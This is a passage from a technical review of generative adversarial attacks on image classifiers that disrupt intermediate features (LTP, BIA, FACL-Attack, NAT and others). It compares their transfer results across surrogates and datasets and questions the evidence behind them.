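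## Generators that attack intermediate features

GAP and CDA both train on the surrogate's class scores. Those scores are specific to the surrogate's task, and an unseen model may have a different task, such as sorting aircraft into 100 variants. A generator can instead disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, which are the activations of a layer between the image and the output. PGA attacks features because its surrogate has no class scores, but two earlier attacks target features even though their surrogates do have class scores. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) introduced one of them, known as LTP, and Zhang and colleagues introduced the other, BIA, a year later.

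Both attacks rest on roughly the same argument:

1. A classifier's last layers encode the classes of its own task, so an attack on them exploits details that other models may lack.
2. The middle layers of different networks respond to similar patterns, such as textures, even when the architecture, training data or task differs.
3. A perturbation that badly disrupts one network's middle layers should therefore disrupt another's, and the later layers will carry the damage through to the output.

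The evidence that different classifiers learn similar features is strong for the last layers and mixed for the middle ones. The evidence that these shared features let the same perturbation fool several classifiers is mostly indirect.

### What different networks have in common

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how task-specific each layer of a network is. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half's classes. They considered the copied features general if the new network performed as well as one trained on those classes from the start.

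When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on different classes, the first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, the third lost a little, and layers 4 to 7 lost more. Accuracy also fell at the middle layers when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same classes, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the copied ones. This co-adaptation caused most of the loss in layers 3 to 5, while specialised features caused most of it in layers 6 and 7.

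Late layers seem to be task-specific. The first layers were the most general, but according to Nakka and Salzmann, they detect edges and colours, which take a larger perturbation to disrupt than the budget allows.

For the middle layers, they first looked at the patterns that most strongly activate individual filters, and found similar textures in several convolutional networks. They also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let R be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. R' is the same table for a layer of another network. Then

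CKA(R, R') = ‖R'ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R'ᵀR'‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if their columns are uncorrelated. Roughly, two layers score high when they treat the same pairs of pictures as alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed the measure, checked it on ten networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. CKA matched layers to their counterparts 99.3% of the time, and the best of the older measures managed 45.4%.

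Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Supplementary Material*, compared five layers of VGG-16 and five of ResNet-152 with five of DenseNet-121, using 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the best DenseNet-121 match for each VGG-16 and ResNet-152 layer.

| Layer | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.83 |
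| Fourth | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Deepest | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The middle layer scores highest in both columns, though for ResNet-152 even the deepest layer scores only slightly lower. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the scores measure transfer only across architectures.

Klause and Bunzel (2025) found the opposite in a larger comparison, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They measured CKA among 20 convolutional networks, and the scores were highest in the first layers, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. They averaged over many pairs of layers, including poorly matched ones, which lowers the scores in general but doesn't obviously explain a dip in the middle. They also found no consistent correlation between two networks' similarity and the success of attacks transferred between them. This correlation result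 deserves less weight because most of their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, which left little variation to explain.

When the training data differs, the evidence again favours early layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and found similar representations in the early layers. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined invariances, the changes to a picture that leave a layer's output the same, and found that early layers share more of them across datasets.

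A more basic weakness of CKA is that two networks may respond alike to ordinary photographs while relying on different pixel details, which are what adversarial attacks manipulate. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested for this by altering a picture until one network represented it almost the same way as a picture from another class. With ordinary classifiers, the altered picture still looked like the original. When they gave such pictures to other networks, the networks' predictions agreed more as adversarial training made them more robust. This suggests that ordinary classifiers, the usual targets of transfer attacks, share the fewest of these details. The experiment used the last layer before the classifier's output, so it raises doubts about CKA but doesn't directly test middle layers.

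*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which larger disturbances in the middle layers generally went with better transfer. One of these tested a per-image attack that Huang, Katsman and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). The attack modifies a finished adversarial example so that the features at a chosen layer move further in the direction they have already moved. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of about 4, this lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 45.8% under I-FGSM to 27.7%. The attack worked best when it targeted the end of the third of ResNet-18's four stages.

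Huang and colleagues explain why a middle layer can be the best one to attack without assuming that middle layers are especially similar across networks. In later layers, I-FGSM's direction lies closer to one that fools several networks. The remaining part of the network is also more nearly linear, so pushing in a straight line works better. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary becomes more linear than the boundary that different networks roughly share, and the push overfits to the surrogate. When the researchers added three layers near the end of ResNet-18, late-layer attacks deteriorated less if nonlinear functions followed the added layers, which supports this explanation. It doesn't carry over unchanged to LTP and BIA, which don't push along a fixed direction, but it does mean that the best layer to attack need not have the most widely shared features.

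Nakka and Salzmann provide the most direct evidence that LTP damages similar features in different classifiers. They found that the filters it disrupts most in VGG-16, ResNet-152 and SqueezeNet respond to similar textures, but they show only a few filters and judged the similarity by eye.

### LTP: pushing the features apart

LTP trains its generator in the same way as CDA but replaces the loss. With f_ℓ(x) for the surrogate's activations at layer ℓ, the generator maximises

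L_feat(x, x') = ‖ f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x') ‖²

which is the sum of the squared changes in all the activations. If a layer had only three activations, and the attack changed them from (3, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 1), the loss would be 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The loss needs no label, and the layers after ℓ play no part in training. Nothing in it even asks for a wrong prediction. The generator just has to make the features as different as it can, and misclassification follows as a side effect.

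The attacker must choose which layer of the surrogate to attack. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators on 10,000 images against about five layers in each surrogate and compared their fooling rates. The best layer hardly depended on the target classifier, so an attacker can choose it once per surrogate.

These are the average fooling rates on four unseen models at a budget of 10, with generators trained on all of ImageNet:

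| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |

All three attacks exceeded 96% on the surrogates themselves, so nearly all the difference is in transfer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP was half a point worse than CDA on VGG-16 itself but 13 points better on other models, as expected from the argument. The gain varied a lot with the surrogate and target. Against Inception-v3, LTP raised the rate from 57.7% to 86.0% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, but only from 43.2% to 46.6% with VGG-16. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that LTP and CDA had the highest success rates of the generators on standard convolutional networks. The loss doesn't fully explain LTP's transfer, since Nakka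 and Salzmann found that attacks transfer much less well when PGD optimises the same loss image by image.

The next tests used different training images for the generator, and then different training data for the surrogate as well. The table gives average fooling rates on unseen ImageNet classifiers, again at a budget of 10.

| Surrogate's data | Generator's pictures | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
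| ImageNet | ImageNet | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | Comics | 76.9% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | Paintings | 72.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | X-rays | 41.2% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| X-rays | Comics | 60.9% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| X-rays | Paintings | 68.0% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| X-rays | X-rays | 37.1% | 34.5% | 60.4% |

LTP performed best in every row. More surprisingly, training on X-rays weakened the attacks more than using an X-ray surrogate did. For all three attacks, a generator trained on paintings against the X-ray model beat one trained on X-rays against ImageNet models. So an unrelated surrogate may be less of an obstacle than it seems, as long as the training pictures are varied. However, the surrogate was again CheXNet, which probably kept some features from its initial training on ImageNet.

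Nakka and Salzmann stress that LTP beat CDA by 18.5 points on average with CheXNet as the surrogate. GAP was a stronger rival, and LTP beat it by only 2.7 points when both were trained on paintings. They also attacked a much deeper layer than usual in CheXNet, the last of the five positions they had compared in DenseNet-121, which has the same architecture. This doesn't fit well with the case for attacking middle layers. Fooling rates from different papers aren't safe to compare. CDA, trained on comics against CheXNet, fooled DenseNet-121 on 48.1% of images in Nakka and Salzmann's test and 31.8% in the original CDA test.

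Finally, Nakka and Salzmann attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct boxes and correct labels. The targets were four versions of the SSD detector, each built on a different network. The generators were trained only against ImageNet classifiers, and the perturbation budget was 16. Without an attack, the detectors averaged 62.7 mAP. Generators trained on comics reduced this to 22.2 with GAP, 21.1 with CDA and 10.0 with LTP. Generators trained on ImageNet pictures reduced it to 14.5, 14.4 and 9.3, respectively. CDA narrowly did best in one case, when the surrogate was VGG-16 and the training pictures came from ImageNet (9.7 against 10.2).

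These large drops count against the idea that generators only learn to exploit one set of labels. Even GAP and CDA, which train on class scores, greatly reduced a detector's performance. But detectors usually start from networks already trained on ImageNet. If these four did, they had more in common with the surrogates than the change of task suggests.

### BIA: turning the features away

BIA's generator trains on ImageNet pictures against an ImageNet classifier and then attacks classifiers for other datasets, about which the attacker knows nothing. Its loss is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features at one layer L, which the generator minimises:

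cos( f_L(x'), f_L(x) )

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. BIA's loss therefore rewards only a change in the pattern of activations, while LTP's rewards any large change, including one that merely amplifies them. For the earlier clean activations of (3, 0, 1), an attack that doubles them to (6, 0, 2) scores 10 on LTP's loss, more than the 8 for changing them to (1, 2, 1). But the doubled activations have a cosine similarity of 1 with the originals, the same as if nothing had changed, while (1, 2, 1) has a similarity of 0.52 and is the more successful attack under BIA's loss.

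Zhang and colleagues added two optional modules. Random normalisation deals with differences in brightness and contrast between datasets. The pixel values of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, vary only about half as much as ImageNet's. During training, the module transforms both the clean and the attacked picture:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ') / σ' + μ

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation for pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and μ' and σ' are drawn at random from normal distributions with means 0.50 and 0.75, respectively. ImageNet classifiers begin by subtracting μ and dividing by σ. Applying that step to RN(x) gives (x − μ')/σ', so the module in effect replaces the surrogate's fixed normalisation with a random one.

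The module is meant to add variety, but it also lowers contrast considerably. Dividing by about 0.75 instead of ImageNet's σ of about 0.23 leaves the surrogate with roughly a third of the normal contrast. When Zhang and colleagues raised the centre of σ' from 0.25 to 0.75, accuracy on the fine-grained datasets fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Since 0.25 is close to the normal value, some of the module's benefit may come from low contrast rather than randomness. With a VGG-19 surrogate, ordinary data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) slightly weakened the attack on fine-grained classifiers.

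The other module, domain-agnostic attention, makes the generator concentrate on the main object. A layer's output consists of many channels, each a small map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. On unfamiliar pictures, some channels respond to the object and others to irrelevant background. Averaging over all C channels should cancel many of these individual errors:

A = | Σ_i [f_L(x)]_i | / C

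The result is a single map with a weight for each position. BIA multiplies both sets of features by it before comparing them:

cos( A ⊙ f_L(x'), A ⊙ f_L(x) )

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. If three channels have the values 4, 2 and 3 at a point on a car and 0, 1 and 0.5 at a point on the road, the weights are 3 and 0.5. Changes to the car's features then count six times as much as equal changes to the road's.

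The modules sometimes conflict. They usually reinforced each other with VGG-16 as the surrogate, but the combination was less effective with DenseNet-169. With ResNet-152, combining them worked best on fine-grained datasets and ImageNet, but random normalisation alone worked better on the coarse datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' pictures of the feature maps, random normalisation strengthened VGG-16's response to the object but weakened DenseNet-169's. They suggest that the modules conflict because attention computed from the weakened response directs the generator to the wrong places.

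### BIA on seven foreign datasets

Zhang and colleagues call four of the foreign datasets coarse-grained because their classes are broad: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN. The three fine-grained datasets cover 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants, and the researchers attacked three classifiers of different designs on each. The perturbation budget was 10 throughout. The table gives mean accuracy after the attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 90.85% on the fine-grained datasets and 85.42% on the coarse-grained ones.

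| Datasets | Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA with attention | BIA with random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | VGG-16 | 69.94% | 51.07% | 40.65% | 43.17% |
| Fine | VGG-19 | 63.64% | 58.71% | 42.68% | 47.78% |
| Fine | ResNet-152 | 57.36% | 47.08% | 41.60% | 38.67% |
| Fine | DenseNet-169 | 61.91% | 29.23% | 20.75% | 27.72% |
| Coarse | VGG-16 | 65.97% | 59.94% | 59.66% | 57.30% |
| Coarse | VGG-19 | 74.30% | 59.93% | 60.14% | 58.35% |
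| Coarse | ResNet-152 | 65.92% | 64.59% | 64.76% | 61.98% |
| Coarse | DenseNet-169 | 65.14% | 66.73% | 67.32% | 62.85% |

On the fine-grained datasets (birds, cars and aircraft), BIA beat CDA, and DenseNet-169 was by far the best surrogate. BIA trained against it lowered mean accuracy from 90.85% to 29.23%, and to 20.75% with attention. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, plain BIA was only 5 points ahead of CDA. Zhang and colleagues also trained against all four surrogates at once and report a large improvement over VGG-16 alone. But on the one classifier design they tested for the fine-grained datasets, the four together did about as well as DenseNet-169 alone on birds, 2 points worse on cars and 9 points worse on aircraft.

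BIA was much weaker on the coarse datasets. With DenseNet-169, plain BIA did slightly worse than CDA, although Zhang and colleagues say that their methods consistently surpass earlier ones on these datasets. The effect also varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. With VGG-16, BIA lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100, but only from 77.6% to 69.5% on STL-10 and from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN. The strongest attack on SVHN in the main comparison, which used DenseNet-169 and random normalisation, left accuracy at 81.5%. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation over five training runs with VGG-16 was at most about 2 points on each dataset tested.

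One possible reason a classifier of 200 bird species is easier to attack than one of ten digits is that ImageNet contains birds, cars and aircraft but hardly anything like a close-up of a house number. Fine-grained classifiers also depend on small details of texture, which a feature attack is well suited to disrupt. How the models were trained may also matter. Researchers usually build fine-grained classifiers by retraining an ImageNet network, and train classifiers for tiny pictures from scratch. If that was the case here, the bird, car and aircraft models kept features learned from the surrogate's training dataset, and the coarse models are the better test of transfer to an unrelated target.

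A retest of BIA suggests that transfer also depends on the surrogate's architecture, even when the attack targets features instead of class scores. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that BIA with a VGG-19 surrogate succeeded on 39.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 68.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 22.1% and 45.8% with DenseNet-169. The paper attributes this to the CIFAR classifiers' VGG-like design. None of the surrogates it tried exceeded 13% on the other two coarse datasets.

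Zhang and colleagues also trained generators on 5,794 bird pictures instead of ImageNet, using a bird classifier as the model to attack. BIA lowered the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from about 74% to 44.2%, or to 37.2% with attention, while CDA lowered it to 51.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 83% under both attacks. Features learned from birds apparently have enough in common with those for other full-sized photographs for the attacks to transfer, but not with those for tiny images.

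### How deep to attack

If networks have more in common at some layers than at others, transfer should depend on which layer the generator attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained BIA against layers at several depths. Shallow and middle layers gave better transfer to other datasets, while deep layers gave better transfer between ImageNet models. In ResNet-152, which has 50 residual blocks in four stages, the best layers were after block 3 for the coarse-grained datasets and after block 11 for the fine-grained ones. A layer near the end worked better for ImageNet classifiers.

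This is probably the best evidence for the overall argument. The best layer to attack is earlier when the unseen model's task is less like ImageNet, as one would expect from Yosinski and colleagues' results. This also suggests that always attacking the middle layers is too simple a rule. When the task stays the same, specialised late features are an advantage because the unseen model has learned them too.

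LTP and BIA both favour a late layer for attacks within ImageNet, though LTP gets worse results from the very last one. Their findings seem to conflict mostly because LTP's "middle" layer is much deeper than BIA's. In ResNet-152, LTP attacks the end of the third stage, after 47 of the 50 blocks, while BIA's standard choice is the end of the second stage, after block 11. The two papers do disagree about early layers. At a budget of 10, Nakka and Salzmann found them poor targets, but an early layer was BIA's best choice against the coarse datasets.

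In the coarse results, early layers might work best on CIFAR and SVHN because the images are small rather than because the classes are unfamiliar. These images are only 32 pixels wide, and a network designed for 224 pixels shrinks them to almost nothing by its last layers. Attacks on classifiers of shrunken ImageNet photographs could separate the two explanations.

The best layer to attack also varies with the surrogate. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that per-image attacks transferred best when they targeted a middle layer of VGG-19, Inception-v3 or ResNet-50, but a deeper layer of DenseNet-121. As with LTP, the pattern was similar across the unseen models the researchers attacked.

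This stability matters because the attacker has to choose a layer somehow. *NAT* (2025), which describes a later attack on single neurons, points out that LTP and BIA both need held-out models to select the layer at least once. This is a minor problem for attacks within ImageNet, since the attacker can test on any downloaded classifier. It is a bigger problem for BIA because its best layer depends on how far the unseen model's data is from ImageNet, and the attacker isn't supposed to know that. Huang and colleagues select the layer using only the surrogate. They measure how much each candidate attack disturbs every layer and choose the latest layer that still shows a peak. On CIFAR-10 this gave the best layer, or nearly the best, for all four of their surrogates, but they designed the method for their own per-image attack, not for generators.

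## Later feature attacks: frequency, text guidance, single neurons and image structure

LTP and BIA train a generator to change the surrogate's features at one middle layer as much as possible. Most later attacks keep a similar loss and try to fix something else that limits transfer, such as which frequencies the perturbation disturbs or how few neurons it affects. Several use VGG-16 as the surrogate with a perturbation budget of 10 and are tested on Zhang and colleagues' nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, so their results are unusually easy to compare. Those classifiers average 90.85% accuracy without an attack and 51.07% under plain BIA.

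### Frequency bands

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of brightness and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Yang, Jeong and Yoon, in *FACL-Attack* (2024), argue that colour and fine texture differ between kinds of images, while the shapes in the middle frequencies vary little. BIA's loss treats all frequencies alike, so its generator may learn to disturb features that matter only on ImageNet.

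FACL-Attack changes the training loop in two places. First, it randomises each training picture before the generator receives it:

T(x) = DCT⁻¹( M ⊙ DCT(x + ξ) )

Here ξ is random noise and M is a mask that multiplies each wave's strength. The mask is 1 in the middle band and a random number between 0.99 and 1.01 elsewhere. Second, the method filters the clean and attacked pictures into a version with only the middle band and a version with only the other two, and passes all four through the surrogate. It then adds this loss to BIA's:

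cos(m, m') − cos(o, o')

where m and m' are the clean and attacked features from the middle band, and o and o' are those from the outer bands. Minimising the loss pushes the middle-band features apart and holds the outer-band features together.

Yang and colleagues tested each change separately. The table gives mean accuracy after the attack, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet models |
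|---|---|---|
| BIA | 51.07% | 24.86% |
| BIA with randomised pictures | 46.24% | 20.28% |
| BIA with the band loss | 45.36% | 20.70% |
| Both changes | 44.05% | 19.66% |

Either change alone gives most of the benefit, so their effects largely overlap. The ImageNet column also includes the surrogate. On the six unseen models alone, accuracy was 28.7% under BIA, 25.7% under LTP and 22.7% under FACL-Attack.

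The gain is clear, but the reason for it is less so. The mask changes the outer bands by at most 1%, whereas the noise has a standard deviation of 8, apparently in pixel values, and reaches every band, including the middle one. The randomisation is therefore probably little more than ordinary noise. When Yang and colleagues randomised all the bands instead, accuracy on the birds, cars and aircraft was 47.24%, which they compare with 44.05% for the full method. But if that variant left out the band loss, as their description suggests, the fair comparison is with 46.24%, and sparing the middle band lowers accuracy by only one point.

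The theory also fits poorly with the explanation given for LTP's transfer. Nakka and Salzmann attributed it to textures that many networks respond to, while FACL-Attack treats fine texture as specific to a domain. Both could be partly right, since a coarse texture can fall in the middle frequency band.

### Text guidance

*GAMA* (2022) addresses a different problem, that earlier generators ignore which objects a picture contains. Most were trained on pictures with one dominant object, and they did poorly when trained against classifiers that label several objects in a scene. GAMA uses CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders were trained on 400 million captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers, or features, for a picture and a matching sentence. It trains its generator using these text and image features alongside the surrogate's own features.

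*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by the team behind FACL-Attack, applies the same idea to ordinary pictures. Its method, PDCL-Attack, turns each training picture's class label into text and uses CLIP's encoding of that text in a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of features together and pushes others apart. It also uses prompt learning, which replaces a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a" with numbers learned in training. Unlike LTP and BIA, PDCL-Attack requires class labels for the training pictures.

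*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both attacks alongside BIA. On the birds, cars and aircraft, mean accuracy was 48.56% under GAMA and 43.91% under PDCL-Attack, which is 2.5 and 7.2 points lower than under BIA. PDCL-Attack does about as well as FACL-Attack, which needs neither text nor a second model.

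These averages can't show how much the text itself contributes. CLIP also adds an image encoder trained on hundreds of times as many images as the surrogate, and a second model might help even if the sentences were meaningless. A good control would keep CLIP's image features and shuffle the labels.

*Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) argues that earlier work chose the text by random sampling, which biases the choice and limits each scene to two categories. Its method, GACRS, selects text by clustering and trains on easy images before harder ones.

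### One generator per neuron

Krishna Kanth Nakka, who also worked on LTP, and Alexandre Alahi noticed in *NAT* that LTP and BIA each produce nearly the same pattern for every image. To find out why, they measured how much LTP changed each neuron (one of 512 channels) in the VGG-16 layer it attacks. About 83% of the neurons hardly changed, and one changed far more than the rest. The eight that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and such circles appeared in LTP's perturbations.

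LTP's squared loss may encourage this. Changing one activation by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while changing ten activations by 3 each adds 90, so the generator can increase the loss more by concentrating on the activations that are easiest to change. The resulting perturbation works on an unseen model only if that model also depends on circular textures.

NAT keeps LTP's loss and layer but applies the loss to a single neuron j:

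‖ f_ℓ^j(x) − f_ℓ^j(x') ‖²

Each neuron gets its own generator. Training 512 generators on all of ImageNet would take a lot of compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each on about 3% of the dataset, which took 15 minutes per generator. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 in full.

The first result uses only the top-ranked generator, so the attacker submits one picture, as with any other transfer attack. These are average fooling rates at a budget of 10:

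| Unseen models | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% |

Over all 41 models, this generator averaged 60.6% and LTP 44.6%. But BIA did about 1 point better than this generator on the two ViT models and on AlexNet, an old convolutional network.

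Part of the gain comes from choosing a good neuron rather than from attacking one neuron at a time. The 40 fully trained generators ranged from 39.6% to 64.4%, with a mean of 51.3%, and 35 of them beat LTP by the published averages. These 40 were the best of 512, so a neuron picked at random would probably do worse. The ranking also used DenseNet-121, one of the 41 test models, but that doesn't account for all of the gain. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the neurons on VGG-16 itself, neuron 329 came first, and its generator averaged 56.4%, still 12 points above LTP.

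Attacking a single circular-texture neuron, neuron 241, works about as well as attacking the whole layer, which supports their diagnosis quite well. The generator for this neuron averaged 43.4%, close to LTP's result, and produces a pattern much like those of LTP and BIA.

In the second result, the attacker can query the unseen model. The attacker makes a picture with each generator, submits them one after another, and succeeds if any of them changes the label. With ten pictures, the average fooling rate rose to 93.9% on convolutional networks, 44.9% on transformers and 74.1% on the hybrid group. With forty, it reached 96.2%, 53.5% and 79.1%. This is a different kind of attack because the attacker needs the unseen model's answers to know when to stop. The result also compares several attempts by NAT with a single attempt by each older attack. Testing NAT against ten LTP generators, trained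 against different layers or surrogates, would be a fairer comparison.

Nakka and Alahi describe the generators as complementary, which is only partly true for transformers. Each of the first ten generators fooled the seven transformers on an average of 15% to 27% of pictures. If their successes were independent, at least one of the ten would succeed on about 92% of pictures. In fact, at least one succeeded on only 44.9%, so the generators tend to fail on the same pictures.

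On the birds, cars and aircraft, one generator lowered mean accuracy to 40.94%, and ten queries lowered it to 17.97%.

### Keeping the generator steady

Jeong and colleagues study the features inside the generator, whereas the attacks so far differ in what they do to the surrogate's features. They compared the features from each of a standard generator's six residual blocks with the true outline of the object. They split the features into a foreground and a background cluster, then divided the area shared by the foreground cluster and the object by the total area the two cover. With BIA, this overlap fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 30.2% in the late ones. They conclude that the generator gradually loses the object's outline and scatters its perturbation over the background.

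Their remedy is a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, whose weights θ' follow the weights θ of the generator in training:

θ' ← 0.999 θ' + 0.001 θ

After every update, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the current generator, so it behaves like an average over roughly the last thousand updates. An added loss compares the two networks' features in the first two blocks:

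Σ w_ℓ · max( 0, τ − cos(g_ℓ, g'_ℓ) )

Here g_ℓ and g'_ℓ are the features of the generator and the teacher at block ℓ, and w_ℓ is a learned weight. The penalty applies only when the similarity between the two features falls below the threshold τ. After training, the attacker discards the generator and uses the teacher, so an attack still takes one pass.

This loss only stops the early blocks from changing quickly. It has no term for objects, and the link to object outlines is a hypothesis about why the loss helps. Jeong and colleagues tested the method by adding it to six attacks. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the overlap across blocks, which should fall if the hypothesis is right. The last column gives the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, on 21 ImageNet classifiers.

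| Base attack | Spread of overlap | Accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft | Change on ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 2.77 → 1.51 | 69.94% → 54.82% | −6.89 |
| LTP | 2.59 → 2.98 | 49.91% → 40.76% | −6.34 |
| BIA | 2.82 → 2.06 | 51.07% → 47.10% | −1.04 |
| GAMA | 2.46 → 1.41 | 48.56% → 46.09% | −1.12 |
| FACL-Attack | 2.19 → 1.17 | 44.05% → 41.78% | −1.07 |
| PDCL-Attack | 2.08 → 0.71 | 43.91% → 43.06% | −0.07 |

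The teacher helped the two oldest attacks most. CDA's gain on ImageNet models came from convolutional networks, and accuracy on every other design changed by less than a point. LTP gained across all the designs, and with the teacher it did better on the birds, cars and aircraft than any of the newer attacks.

LTP is also the main counterexample to the hypothesis, because its spread rose and it still had the second-largest gains. PDCL-Attack's spread fell by about two thirds, to the lowest value in the table, but it gained almost nothing. A steadier overlap with the object therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the teacher improves transfer.

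An ablation with BIA separates the effect of the averaged teacher from that of the added loss. On the birds, cars and aircraft, averaging alone lowered accuracy from 51.07% to 48.46%, about two thirds of the total gain, and adding the loss lowered it further to 47.10%. On the ImageNet models, averaging alone weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 45.17% to 48.23%, and adding the loss brought it down to 44.13%. Jeong and colleagues report gains from every component, but averaging alone gave none on the ImageNet models.

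The gain of about 4 points on the birds, cars and aircraft is probably somewhat overstated, because the settings were chosen after seeing these same tests. With four other weights for the added loss, accuracy was between 48.3% and 50.1%. Moving the teacher a fiftieth of the way at each update, instead of a thousandth, removed the gain, with accuracy at 51.2%. Three runs with different random seeds reproduced most of the gain, ending between 47.1% and 48.0%. The repeat runs did not reproduce the one-point gain on ImageNet models, where they ended between 45.9% and 46.3%, slightly worse than BIA without a teacher.

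### Errors that the attack repairs

A perturbation sometimes corrects a model's wrong prediction. Jeong and colleagues propose measuring this with the accidental correction rate, the share of initially misclassified pictures that the model classifies correctly after the attack.

In the earlier example of ten pictures, the classifier got three wrong before the attack, and the attack corrected one of them, the boat. The accidental correction rate is therefore 33%. The paper pairs it with a success rate that counts only pictures the model originally got right. Five of those seven became wrong, which gives 71%. Together the two rates determine the accuracy after the attack:

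A' = A(1 − S) + (1 − A)R

where A is the accuracy before the attack, S the success rate and R the accidental correction rate. For the ten pictures this gives 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.3, or 30%.

The formula also shows why the new measure rarely changes how an attack is judged. R applies only to pictures the classifier got wrong before the attack, which are about 9% of all pictures for the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Adding the teacher to BIA lowered R from 10.58% to 9.66%, which accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

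Weak attacks have higher correction rates, but accuracy can still fall when a larger share of errors is corrected than of correct answers spoiled, because the two rates are percentages of different totals. At a budget of 4, BIA with the teacher corrected 14.4% of the errors and spoiled 7.9% of the correct answers. There were about ten times as many correct answers as errors, so accuracy fell from 90.85% to 84.95%.

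### Surrogates trained without labels

All these methods normally use an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* replaces it with two vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures. DINO learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The paper associates DINO's features with structure and MAE's with texture, and its attack, dSVA, trains one generator to disrupt both. The attack also uses the transformers' self-attention, through which each patch draws on information from the others.

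The reasoning resembles the case for attacking middle layers. A network that never learned class labels can't have features specialised for them, so more of its features may be shared with other models. But dSVA also switches from a convolutional network to transformers and uses two surrogates instead of one. Any of these three changes could improve transfer, and comparing dSVA with BIA on VGG-16 can't separate their effects. PGA's surrogates also learned without labels, but they were small networks trained on a few thousand pictures, so they provide little evidence about large pretrained transformers.

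### Large and small gains

The table shows the main results for birds, cars and aircraft. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and the surrogate is VGG-16 unless the table lists another.

| Attack | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| BIA | 51.07% |
| GAMA | 48.56% |
| BIA with the teacher | 47.10% |
| FACL-Attack | 44.05% |
| PDCL-Attack | 43.91% |
| NAT, one generator | 40.94% |
| LTP with the teacher | 40.76% |
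| BIA with its attention module | 40.65% |
| BIA, DenseNet-169 surrogate | 29.23% |
| BIA with attention, DenseNet-169 surrogate | 20.75% |
| NAT, ten queries | 17.97% |

BIA with its attention module, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, did at least as well as every later single-picture attack here. The later papers mostly compare their attacks with BIA without the module, which makes the progress since then look larger than it was.

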